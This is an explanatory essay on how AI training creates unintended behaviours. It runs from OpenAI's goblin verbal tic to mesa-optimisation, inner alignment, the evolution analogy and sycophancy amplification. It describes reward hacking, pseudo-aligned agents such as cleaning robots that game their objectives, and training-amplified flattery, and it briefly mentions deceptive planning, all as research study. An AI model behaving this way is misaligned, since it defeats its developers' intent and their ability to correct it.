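# Designed Optimisation and Emergent Selection Pressures in AI Training

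## What does a developer choose in training, and what is selected anyway?

Developers make most modern AI systems by training them. They choose a numerical measure of success, a body of data and an algorithm, and a computer then repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers so that its outputs score better. This deliberate pressure is designed optimisation. Training also strengthens habits nobody meant to strengthen, because the measure may have a flaw, the algorithm may have side effects, and people reuse a system's outputs as data and decide which versions of it to release. These unplanned influences are emergent selection pressures. Both kinds of pressure act on the same system at the same time, and a company can take months to work out which produced a given habit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has documented one such case in detail.

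### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why successive ChatGPT models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Programmers noticed it most. ChatGPT described a flaw in code written by Barron Roth, a product manager at a technology company, as a "classic little goblin", and he counted more than 20 unprompted mentions of goblins, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene*.

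The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of the model GPT-5.1. Users complained that it was oddly over-familiar, and the company began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to add them to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can nearly triple in use and still be rare, and the level did not look especially alarming at the time.

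A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise in creature mentions, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could pick. Nerdy added a standing instruction, or system prompt, before the conversation. The prompt asked for a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts OpenAI has published don't mention any creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

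The prompt could explain some of that, but the rise from one release to the next pointed to training. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. One reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) stood out. It was designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, and in 76.2% of the audited datasets it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. That figure shows the direction of the bias but not its size, though a small difference can be enough when repeated updates compound it. OpenAI does not explain why the signal favoured these words.

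The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared in responses to people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked the rate of creature words during training, both with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose in nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to the model's other responses. The inference is reasonable, but it is based on this correlation, and OpenAI describes no comparison run in which the same model was trained without the Nerdy reward.

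The habit also spread through reused data. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, and the model came to mention creatures more often. Some of its answers, including ones with creatures, then became examples that it was later trained to imitate. When staff searched the example data for the next model, GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

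OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward signal that favoured creatures, and filtered out training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. It used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. It is unclear from the published account how much of this came from recycled answers and how much from the reward itself, which may still have been in place when training began.

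As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to GPT-5.5's instructions in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* gives the wording: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or any other creature, unless it is clearly relevant to the query. People found the line within days of the model's release, and the discussion that followed seems to have prompted OpenAI's explanation, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. An instruction like this suppresses a habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that removes the line, for users who want the goblin references back.

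### How a language model is trained

The goblins passed through most stages of language model development, so they are a convenient example for explaining those stages.

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside it. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the model does on its training data. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, describes training as gradually tweaking the parameters to lower such a number. When a higher number is better, as with the Nerdy signal, practitioners call it a *reward* instead.

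*Gradient descent* is the usual method for the tweaking. For each parameter the computer works out how the loss would change under a tiny nudge, and it then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of those sensitivities and η for the step size. The literature calls this search over parameters outer optimisation, to distinguish it from any search that a trained model does itself when it runs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes AI as "grown more than designed", since it is mostly the product of repeating one simple step with an enormous amount of computing power. He calls the company's large training runs experiments and says the results sometimes surprise the people running them.

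In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model reads a vast collection of text, and the loss penalises it for giving a low probability to the actual next token. Everything developers do afterwards is called post-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements in general-purpose systems increasingly come from this stage. *Supervised fine-tuning*, one part of post-training, uses the same loss on a smaller set of example answers for the model to imitate. People write some of these examples and models write others, and goblins got back into training through the model-written ones.

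In *reinforcement learning* the model writes its own answers, known as rollouts. A grader (a program or another model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If s is the prompt, a the answer, π(a|s) the probability that the model gives to that answer and R the reward, the basic update, or policy gradient, follows

∇J = E[ R(s,a) · ∇log π(a|s) ]

where J is the average reward and E means an average over the model's own answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, points out that this is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient with one change: each answer now counts in proportion to its reward. Reinforcement learning is then close to having a model imitate itself, with its better-scoring answers counting for more. This kinship may be part of why a verbal tic could move so easily from the rewarded rollouts into the fine-tuning data and back.

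Few developers can write down a formula for a good answer, so many train a *reward model* instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the approach as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit the reward model to these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, by first fine-tuning a model, then training a reward model, and then using reinforcement learning against that reward model.

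Developers usually add a penalty to the reward as well. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a set-up in which the model loses reward as its answers drift from those of the fine-tuned model it started from. This keeps its answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to judge. Humans may be only indirectly involved in judging by this stage. Pachocki says that when OpenAI rewards a model for following a written specification of good behaviour, an AI usually does the evaluating.

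A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the parameters at some point in training. Developers test checkpoints, resume training from them and pick one to release. *Deployment* is the use of a model for real work, by the public or inside the company. Reuse of outputs, which did much to spread the goblins, is a normal step in this sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, lists rejection sampling among the standard stages. In rejection sampling, developers generate several answers to each prompt, keep the best-scoring ones and fine-tune the model on those. This also preserves any incidental trait that raises an answer's score.

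### Two kinds of pressure

Designed optimisation is the pressure a developer deliberately applies by choosing a training objective, data and an algorithm. The Nerdy reward, for example, was designed to push the model towards a playful style. Designing this pressure gives the developer much less control than designing the model itself would.

Emergent selection pressure is any tendency of the development process to strengthen a behaviour that no developer chose to strengthen. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, lists several sources of selection besides reward: quirks of the learning algorithm, memory banks shared by many copies of a model, and developers who adjust training based on their impressions of a model in use.

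"Strengthen" needs a meaning too, and the same essay supplies one. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside a model that influences its actions. The essay's example is a robot's circuit that triggers a grab when rubbish appears near the centre of view. The pattern's influence is the degree to which the model's actions depend on it, and selection means a gain in influence. One could measure this by disabling the pattern and seeing how far the probabilities of the model's actions shift, using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

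influence = KL( model without the pattern ‖ model )

A pattern that matters in many contexts has more influence than one that matters in a single context. The goblin habit gained influence both by becoming more frequent under the Nerdy prompt and by appearing where the prompt was absent. By the essay's own account, this measure is more an illustration than a practical tool, because nobody has a generally reliable way to remove one pattern from a network. OpenAI counted words in outputs, so its evidence is about behaviour, and the circuits behind that behaviour can only be inferred from it.

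Selection in AI training is only partly like Darwinian selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, replies that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more that foresighted agents direct it, and that the development of AI looks more like domestication. Breeding seems the better comparison for training at a company, and breeders too can get traits they didn't plan. Selection in the sense used here requires only a process that makes some patterns more influential than others, without reproduction or a struggle between models.

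### What was wanted, what was scored, what grew

People who discuss a case like the goblins tend to confuse three things. The intended goal is what the developers want the system to do, whether or not they have written it down. The training objective is the loss or reward that the algorithm uses. The third is everything that the whole process strengthened, which may match neither the goal nor the objective.

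Rudner and Toner make a similar distinction, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug promptly without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula in the software, which might reward the robot for keeping clear of other objects and penalise it for slowness. The revealed specification is how the robot behaves in use. They also give a real example, a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants. Amazon wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but the model learned from the résumés of people the company had hired before, and it marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

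However, observed behaviour does not show everything that training has strengthened. A pattern can gain influence in training and appear only later, in a situation that no one tested. An instruction like the one in Codex can also hide a strengthened pattern, so that the behaviour looks repaired although the parameters have not changed.

OpenAI wanted a playful, nerdy voice for the users who asked for one, but the training objective included a score that tended to rank an answer higher if it mentioned a creature. Similar flaws in the reward also occur in small experiments. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compares ways of training a language model to write stories. When the reward came directly from the model's own checking of its work, stray non-English tokens began to appear in the middle of sentences. The paper classes these tokens as reward hacking, meaning that a model scores well by a route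 its developers did not intend. The score for repeated phrases, where lower is better, also rose from 11.51 in the original model to 13.58. Under the paper's proposed method, which uses pairwise comparisons and a curriculum, it was 7.52. Nobody asked for repetition in either case, but the choice of reward changed it considerably.

A flawed reward does not explain the goblins in conversations without the Nerdy prompt, though, because the Nerdy reward never applied there. "The model did what it was rewarded for" is a fair description of only the Nerdy conversations. The same parameters produce answers with and without the prompt, so a change that makes creatures more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under another. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum post of May 2026, describes this as reward leaking through shared parameters. It stresses that the leak requires no agent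 and no strategy on the model's part, and this much follows from the case.

What training strengthens also depends on the model it starts from. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows this using random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right. The researchers took two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an openly available language model. One came from the end of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other from 5 billion tokens later, when the data had shifted towards more curated and task-focused text. Both checkpoints then trained on the same answers with the same rewards but learned different things, so knowing the objective and the data was not enough to predict what the training would strengthen.

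### "Emergent" is a word about intentions

Here, "emergent" means that no developer chose the result, whereas in physics and biology it often describes a property that appears only when many parts interact. A single gradient step applies both the designed and the emergent pressure, so the emergent pressure is not a separate force inside the computer. The algebra of the policy gradient shows this clearly.

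A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the log-probability of the answer is a sum over its tokens:

log π(a|s) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | s, a₍before t₎)

In the policy gradient, a single reward R multiplies every term in the sum. An answer might explain a programming error clearly, with a light touch, and call the error a little goblin. If the answer scores well, the update raises the probability of the clear explanation, the light touch and the goblin, because R does not separate the features the developers had in mind from the others.

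For any fixed prompt, the average of ∇log π over the model's answers is zero, so the expected update equals the covariance between the reward and ∇log π. Features of the answers that correlate positively with the score therefore become more common, while the effects of unrelated features mostly cancel out. Whether a feature correlates with the score depends on the grader and the answers, and the developers' wishes matter only insofar as they shaped the grader. Playfulness correlated with the Nerdy score because OpenAI meant it to, whereas mentions of creatures did so by accident, but the update reinforced both in the same way.

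Suppose a second company wanted a goblin-loving mascot and ran the identical training, with the same data, rewards and random numbers. It would end up with the same parameters as OpenAI, but its goblins would be a product of designed optimisation rather than emergent selection pressure. Telling the two apart therefore requires knowing what the developers were trying to do, from specifications, prompts and the stated purpose of each reward, because the model's weights and loss curve would be the same in both cases. OpenAI's investigators could call the goblins an accident because they knew what the Nerdy signal was for.

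A definition based on developers' intentions is hard to apply because many people work on a large model and they do not all want the same things. Developers may also foresee a side effect and tolerate it, and it is debatable whether they have then chosen it. GPT-5.5 is close to such a case. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company released the model with an instruction to suppress them. Nobody had planned for training to strengthen the habit, but the people who released the model knew about it. It seems best to judge the training pressure and the later decision to release the model separately.

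Emergent habits can be harmless, as when a model picks up courtesy from examples meant to teach it arithmetic. Designed pressure can do plenty of damage, since, as Rudner and Toner note, a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent. But no one is looking for unplanned habits, whether they are harmful or not. OpenAI caught the goblin habit because a researcher had a word to search for. *The goblins are the paperclips* argues that most such leaks will be harder to spot, for instance a drift in how often a model calls a tool, how it formats an answer or how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The post also guesses, without measurements, that leaks of this kind are much more common than the ones people notice. Its reason is sound, since a text search that finds "goblin" will not find a change in tone unless someone already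 suspects one.

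## What are outer and inner optimisation?

Gradient descent searches for parameters that score well, and in the goblin case it found a verbal tic along with the playfulness OpenAI wanted. Some programs also search when they run. A chess program, for example, compares many moves before it plays one. A trained model might do something similar, and it would then need a standard for comparing its options. That standard could differ from the score that shaped the model in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual vocabulary for this possibility.

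### Bottle caps and optimisers

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched through possible tools for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to separate what a designer or training process optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. Most image classifiers are like the cap. Training searched for parameters that produce few errors, and the finished classifier just computes a label.

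"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities (such as outputs, plans or strategies) for those that score highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and a system can reliably produce good results without being one.

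The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. The paper argues against a natural definition of optimisation, on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. The cap meets this definition, and so does Filan's liver, as an optimiser of Filan's bank balance. Without a working liver Filan would earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine what else a liver could do that would bring in much more money. It still seems wrong to call the liver a money-maximiser, because it evolved to help keep a body alive and the income is a consequence of that.

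Filan wanted a definition of "optimiser" that people could apply by reading a program's code, so that they could tell whether the program is an optimiser before running it. In a later review of the post, Filan knew of no such definition.

In a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave another reason to look inside models. Two models can behave identically throughout training, even though one searches for good actions and the other follows a large collection of rules of thumb, and then may behave very differently in a new situation. Because their training scores are the same, predicting which one training will produce requires considering their internal structure.

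It can be hard to say which objective is "explicitly represented" in a program. Filan gave the example of a maze-solving program with a variable called "my_utility", which holds the length of a path, and a function called "my_maximizer", which by mistake minimises whatever it receives. The program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that its objective is the negative of the quantity in "my_utility", because the objective depends on what the program computes, not on how its parts are labelled. A neural network has no such labels, so finding an objective inside one requires tools that show how the network uses each piece of information.

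### Five terms and two gaps

The *outer optimiser* searches over parameters, usually by gradient descent, and the *training objective* guides that search. Hubinger and colleagues call these the base optimizer and the base objective.

If the search produces a model that is itself an optimiser, that model is an *inner optimiser*, and the criterion it uses to compare its options is its *inner objective*. The paper calls these a mesa-optimizer and a mesa-objective, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". In meta-optimisation, engineers add an optimiser above the usual one, such as a system that tunes gradient descent. In mesa-optimisation, the extra optimiser appears below, as the model that gradient descent produces. It is the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, and the paper warns against picturing it as a small agent inside the network. Many trained models may not be inner optimisers,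 in which case they have no inner objective.

The *behavioural objective* is the goal that a system appears to pursue, judging by its actions. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by working backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Any object has a behavioural objective if the standard is low enough. For example, a bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but describing it this way isn't useful.

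A behavioural objective can be informative even when a model has no clear inner objective. Hubinger's example on AXRP was OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play the team video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. The agents looked as if they were trying to win. Nobody had identified the algorithm they ran, but Hubinger guessed that it was mostly a "grab bag of heuristics" that gradient descent had kept because they helped to win games. Training a model to win and seeing it play to win therefore doesn't establish that the model represents winning as a goal.

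A system can go wrong in two places. *Outer alignment* is agreement between the training objective and the intended goal. *Inner alignment* is agreement between the inner objective and the training objective. The names reflect where each gap lies. An outer gap is between the machine learning system and the people outside it, while an inner gap is entirely within the system. OpenAI had an outer gap when it wanted a playful voice and used a score that also favoured goblins. There would have been an inner gap if the score had been exactly right and the model had still ended up searching for something else.

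An inner gap can exist only if there is an inner optimiser, so developers who could reliably prevent inner optimisers from arising would have no inner alignment problem in this sense. If they can't prevent them, they have to close both the outer and inner gaps.

### Why training never selects the inner objective directly

Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relationship between the two optimisers in a pair of nested formulas. In the terms used here, they are

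θ* = argmax over θ of E[ O_training(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_inner(π | θ) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters and E for an average. A policy, π, is a rule for what to do in every situation, and "argmax" means "the choice that gives the highest value". The lower formula describes the model, which follows the policy that scores highest on its inner objective, given its parameters. The upper formula describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy scores highest on the training objective.

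O_inner appears only in the lower formula. It affects the training score through the policy and in no other way. Suppose that two sets of parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, contain different inner objectives but lead to the same actions on all the training data. Then

E[ O_training(π_θ₁) ] = E[ O_training(π_θ₂) ]

and the score gives no reason to prefer either. Whichever the process reaches, it reaches because of its inductive bias (the tendency of an architecture and algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others that score equally well). The policy gradient has the same limitation, since it contains no term for the reason the model gave an answer.

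The formulas are idealised. A real model won't find the best possible policy for its objective, and gradient descent improves parameters in small steps without a guarantee of reaching the best ones. Training also sometimes takes a model's internals into account, such as when developers add a penalty for large parameters. But such penalties are very coarse, and nobody can yet write one that penalises a model for having the wrong goal.

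More informative data doesn't always help either. In the paper's example, a button turns on a lamp ten seconds after each press, and nothing else can turn it on. Training rewards the agent when the lamp is lit. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. Training scores them on their actions, so they get the same score, even though an observer could work out from the data that the lamp is what counts, since the reward arrives with the light and not with the press.

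### The red doors

The paper's main example of an inner gap is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The training objective is 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors happen to be red during training, so a different objective, 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise, gives the same score in every training maze.

Suppose the trained agent now enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If its inner objective is to reach doors, it goes to a blue door and scores 1 on the training objective. If its inner objective is to reach red things, it goes to a red object and scores 0 on the training objective, although it scores 1 on its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call an inner optimiser *robustly aligned* if its objective keeps agreeing with the training objective in new situations, and *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree on the training data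 but differ elsewhere.

The agent might also just get lost. On AXRP, Hubinger distinguishes this from pursuing the wrong goal with a variant in which the agent trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then faces larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. If the agent can't cope with the larger mazes, it has lost its competence. If it moves expertly to the arrow, it is still competent but is pursuing the wrong goal. The second failure is more worrying in a powerful system because the agent can do a lot in pursuit of that goal.

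Once training has stopped, the training objective can no longer correct the agent. The loss or reward plays no part in producing the agent's actions, whereas an inner optimiser computes every action from its inner objective. If developers keep training a model while people use it, they may catch the error afterwards. Hubinger replied to that suggestion that the agent's behaviour in each new maze still depends on how it generalises from the earlier ones, and that the mistakes most worth worrying about are those that no later update can repair.

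### Four cleaning robots

An inner objective can differ in several ways from the training objective and still earn a high score. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate most of these ways with the example of a robot trained to clean a room.

One robot maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It scores well in training because sweeping makes the floor clean. The paper calls this *side-effect alignment*, because the robot pursues its own objective and raises the training objective as a side effect. In use, the robot discovers it can scatter the dust back onto the floor and sweep it up again indefinitely.

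Another robot maximises the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, it cleans the floor because that is the easiest way to get dust. Then it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. This is *instrumental alignment*, because cleaning the floor was a means to the robot's real goal and it has now found a better means.

The sweeper gets the floor clean by pursuing its inner objective, while the dust collector raises its inner objective by getting the floor clean. The paper treats both as special cases of *proxy alignment*, in which some variable X raises both the inner objective and the training objective in the training environment. The robot pursues X for the sake of its inner objective, and its training score rises as well. X is the inner objective itself for the sweeper and the training objective itself for the dust collector. It can also be some other variable, in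 which case the robot scores well without directly pursuing sweeping or cleanliness. In every case, the alignment lasts only as long as X keeps raising both objectives.

*Approximate alignment* occurs because a network has to represent its objective in its own parameters and may not have room for an exact copy of the training objective. A cleaning robot with this problem might have roughly the right idea of a clean room but make mistakes where that idea is too crude. A larger network could reduce the error, but it could also make an inner optimiser more likely, since it can represent more complicated algorithms.

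A cleaning robot might have the objective of minimising the total amount of stuff in existence. If it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, it will clean diligently and score well. If it later learns that the dirt still exists in a bag, it will have no more reason to clean. This is *suboptimality alignment*, in which a misaligned system behaves well because of a flaw in its reasoning. The flaw doesn't have to be a false belief. The robot may use a simple strategy that suits both itself and its developers because it needs a long time to think of a complicated one that suits only itself. With this kind of alignment, better knowledge or more time to think can make the system behave worse.

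These robots are thought experiments. They show that a high training score is compatible with many different objectives, but not how often training would produce any of them. The paper presents the list as a basic classification and says there is no complete theory of what makes pseudo-alignment likely.

### The analogy with evolution

People often explain inner optimisation by comparing it with human evolution. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms with high inclusive genetic fitness, which roughly means leaving many copies of their genes, including through relatives. It produced human brains, which plan and pursue goals, but few people aim to spread their genes. They want things like food, company and comfort, which were associated with reproduction in the past, and some decide not to have children.

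Hubinger and colleagues suggest that goals of this sort save a lot of computation. A child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can avoid doing so without that calculation.

The paper makes limited use of the analogy. A footnote describes it as "evocative" and "to some extent, an existence proof", but unlikely to survive intense scrutiny. On AXRP, Hubinger called humans "relatively non-central" examples of inner optimisers and said it was easy to go astray by thinking about them too much.

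Others have used it to predict how AI training will turn out. *The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist expects the first artificial general intelligence to have goals that bear no resemblance to the loss used to grow it, just as human goals bear little resemblance to evolution's criterion. The optimist thinks experience contradicts this, because developers regularly train systems for very specific tasks and get systems that do them.

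Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the basis of the analogy. Evolution adjusts a genome, which specifies a brain and a way of learning, and each person then learns nearly everything from scratch. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, assuming a conservative two per second, while evolution takes a single step. In AI training, gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that produce the model's behaviour, so it is more like the learning within one person's life than like evolution.

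Pope also denies that modern people are trained systems in a new environment, like the agent facing blue doors. People who grow up in a modern city have been learning from it since birth. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore separate training runs of a similar learning system in different surroundings, so their different results are not very surprising. Pope concludes that the mismatch between human values and genetic fitness is not evidence about AI, and that human learning is a better guide.

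*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this goes too far. A case can still be worth citing even if we understand its mechanism and know that the mechanism doesn't carry over directly. Excluding all such cases would rule out most arguments by analogy.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives a different reply. It grants that the two processes differ greatly. Natural selection had to fit everything into a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent works out a separate adjustment for each of billions or trillions of parameters. But both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". It argues that the differences are not reassuring. A small genome could not hold a complete guide to faking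 friendship, so it was simpler for evolution to make people who really were friendly. Gradient descent has room for vastly more patterns and less need for such shortcuts.

This is a reasonable argument against expecting human-like values from AI training. It is a weaker defence of the original inference, because it gives little indication of how far a model's objective will differ from the one its developers used. The disanalogies Pope lists seem important to that question.

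*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* develops the comparison with breeding instead, because developers choose the data and rewards. It also notes that the human genome contains no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which people took thousands of years to come up with, whereas a language model can readily learn a concept as complex as what its developers intend. The post acknowledges that a model could understand an aim without adopting it. Its claim that developers have "complete control" over the reward is too strong, given what the Nerdy reward turned out to favour.

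The analogy with evolution does support the narrower claim that a model trained with a certain reward need not have the explicit goal of maximising that reward, or even know what the reward is. Steven Byrnes, answering a question in CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), agrees that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, but still finds it a "perfectly fine example" of this point. Pope's argument about separate training runs does not undermine this claim. Our ancestors had no idea what genetic fitness was, so they cannot have been pursuing it even in the environment where evolution shaped them. An outer process can therefore produce an inner optimiser with a different objective. Finding out how often gradient descent does this requires experiments on trained models.

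### Selection and control

The 2019 definition of an optimiser includes only systems that search. Demski (2019) responded in *Selection vs Control* that "optimiser" covers two quite different things, and that the definition leaves one of them out.

A *selection* process tries out options, evaluates each one, and outputs the best it has found. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes a candidate solution and scores it. Bad candidates do no harm, since only the final output matters. A *control* process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile uses sensor readings to adjust its course, and every adjustment affects what it can do next. It flies only one path, so it can't compare that path with others.

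This makes a controller's success harder to measure. One can judge a selection process by comparing its output with a randomly chosen option from the same list. For a controller such as a missile, one has to decide what else it might have done, and perhaps guess its goal too, since it need not represent that goal explicitly.

Demski orders some examples roughly by how much like an agent each one seems. A bottle cap has no sensors and no way to act. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant is like a very complex thermostat. It achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings without any apparent representation of a target. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is, but it probably calculates its course from formulas instead of comparing possible courses. Only one of the examples, a chess program that explicitly searches through moves, counts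 as an optimiser under the 2019 definition. Demski thinks things start to seem like agents somewhat earlier in the ordering.

The omission matters for safety because a trained model could steer events effectively towards a bad outcome without internal search, as a thermostat steers a temperature. Demski tentatively suggests that such a model could be severely misaligned but would be less likely to plan a deception, since explicit planning tends to involve search. Hubinger conceded on AXRP that the definition does not cover every model people should be concerned about. Its advantage is that it picks out a specific structure, so researchers can ask when training would favour that structure.

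Selection and control often occur together. Engineers usually build powerful controllers by putting a search inside them. A chess program is a controller when it plays an opponent, because it can't take moves back, but it chooses each move by selecting among imagined ones. Its search is only as good as its model of the game, while the result depends on the actual game. A search can also contain a controller, because a good search algorithm has to decide which option to test next and can't recover the computing time each test uses.

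Demski tries several ways to define the boundary between selection and control exactly, and finds exceptions to all of them. Perfect feedback doesn't distinguish selection from control, because gradient descent works from noisy estimates and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. The most promising idea is that selection is "offline", so that only the end result counts, while control is "online", so that every step counts. But evolution is surely selection, even though each organism's actions have real consequences throughout its life. Demski remains "still somewhat confused", and suggests that the terms may describe two ways of analysing a system more than two types of system.

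Demski's "selection" is also narrower than the "selection" in "emergent selection pressure", which doesn't require anything to compare a list of alternatives.

### Two separate questions

Outer and inner optimisation differ in where the optimisation happens. Either kind can be designed by developers or emerge unplanned.

| | In the training process | In the running model |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | A loss the developers chose, such as the penalty for mispredicting the next token | Tree search that engineers built into a game-playing program |
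| **Emergent** | A grader's unnoticed bias, such as the Nerdy reward's preference for creature words | A search procedure that training produced without anyone planning it |

The same algorithm can appear in both cells of the right-hand column. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent whose designers built a tree search into its network. They point out that a flexible enough ordinary network might learn a similar search by itself. The two networks could perform nearly identical computations, but only the first would do so by design. Whether large models do learn to search in this way is an empirical question.

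One system can also belong in more than one cell. In 2019 the best chess and Go programs combined a tree search written by engineers with learned rules of thumb that guided it. Developers who build in the search may be able to specify its objective or train that objective directly, which avoids part of the inner alignment problem. But an objective learned from data can still be wrong in situations unlike those in the data.

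A learned optimiser can also be designed rather than emergent. On AXRP, Hubinger described RL², a project in which researchers trained a model across many reinforcement learning environments so that it would learn to do reinforcement learning itself. If the model does run an optimisation procedure, gradient descent produced it, but the researchers hoped for that result. The procedure therefore belongs in the designed row, even though nobody wrote its code or could say exactly what objective it uses.

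The goblins belong only in the lower left-hand cell, because they can be explained without assuming that the model searches for chances to mention goblins. The red-door agent is almost the reverse case. Its developers may have chosen a faultless reward, given only for reaching doors, and the problem is what the finished agent searches for.

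## How do the reward and the algorithm create pressures nobody planned?

The policy gradient makes any feature that correlates with the score more common, whether or not developers wanted it. A short formula gives the size of this effect.

### The arithmetic of reweighting

Suppose that one round of training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight w, which is larger for better-scoring answers, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Let z be any measurable feature of an answer, such as its length, or a 1 if it contains a certain phrase and a 0 if it doesn't. The average of z changes by

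Δ(average z) = Cov(w, z) / E[w]

where E[w] is the average weight and Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to get larger weights. The proof is short. The new average is E[wz]/E[w], and subtracting the old average, E[z], leaves (E[wz] − E[w]E[z])/E[w], whose numerator is the covariance. Biologists use the same relation, as part of the Price equation, to work out how a trait changes when some organisms leave more offspring than others.

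Say that 10% of a model's answers open by complimenting the question, and that these answers get a weight of 1.05 while the rest get 1.00. The average weight is 1.005 and the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0045, so one round raises the share from 10% to about 10.45%. Each round multiplies the odds of a compliment by 1.05. Over 50 rounds the odds grow by a factor of about 11.5, from 1:9 to about 1.27:1, so roughly 56% of answers open with a compliment. After 100 rounds about 94% do.

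In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that the formula is exact for an idealised form of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained against a reward model with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best policy under that objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by the weight w = e^(βr), where r is the reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. They prove a similar result for drawing N answers and keeping the best one. The weight is then U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than the answer being weighted.

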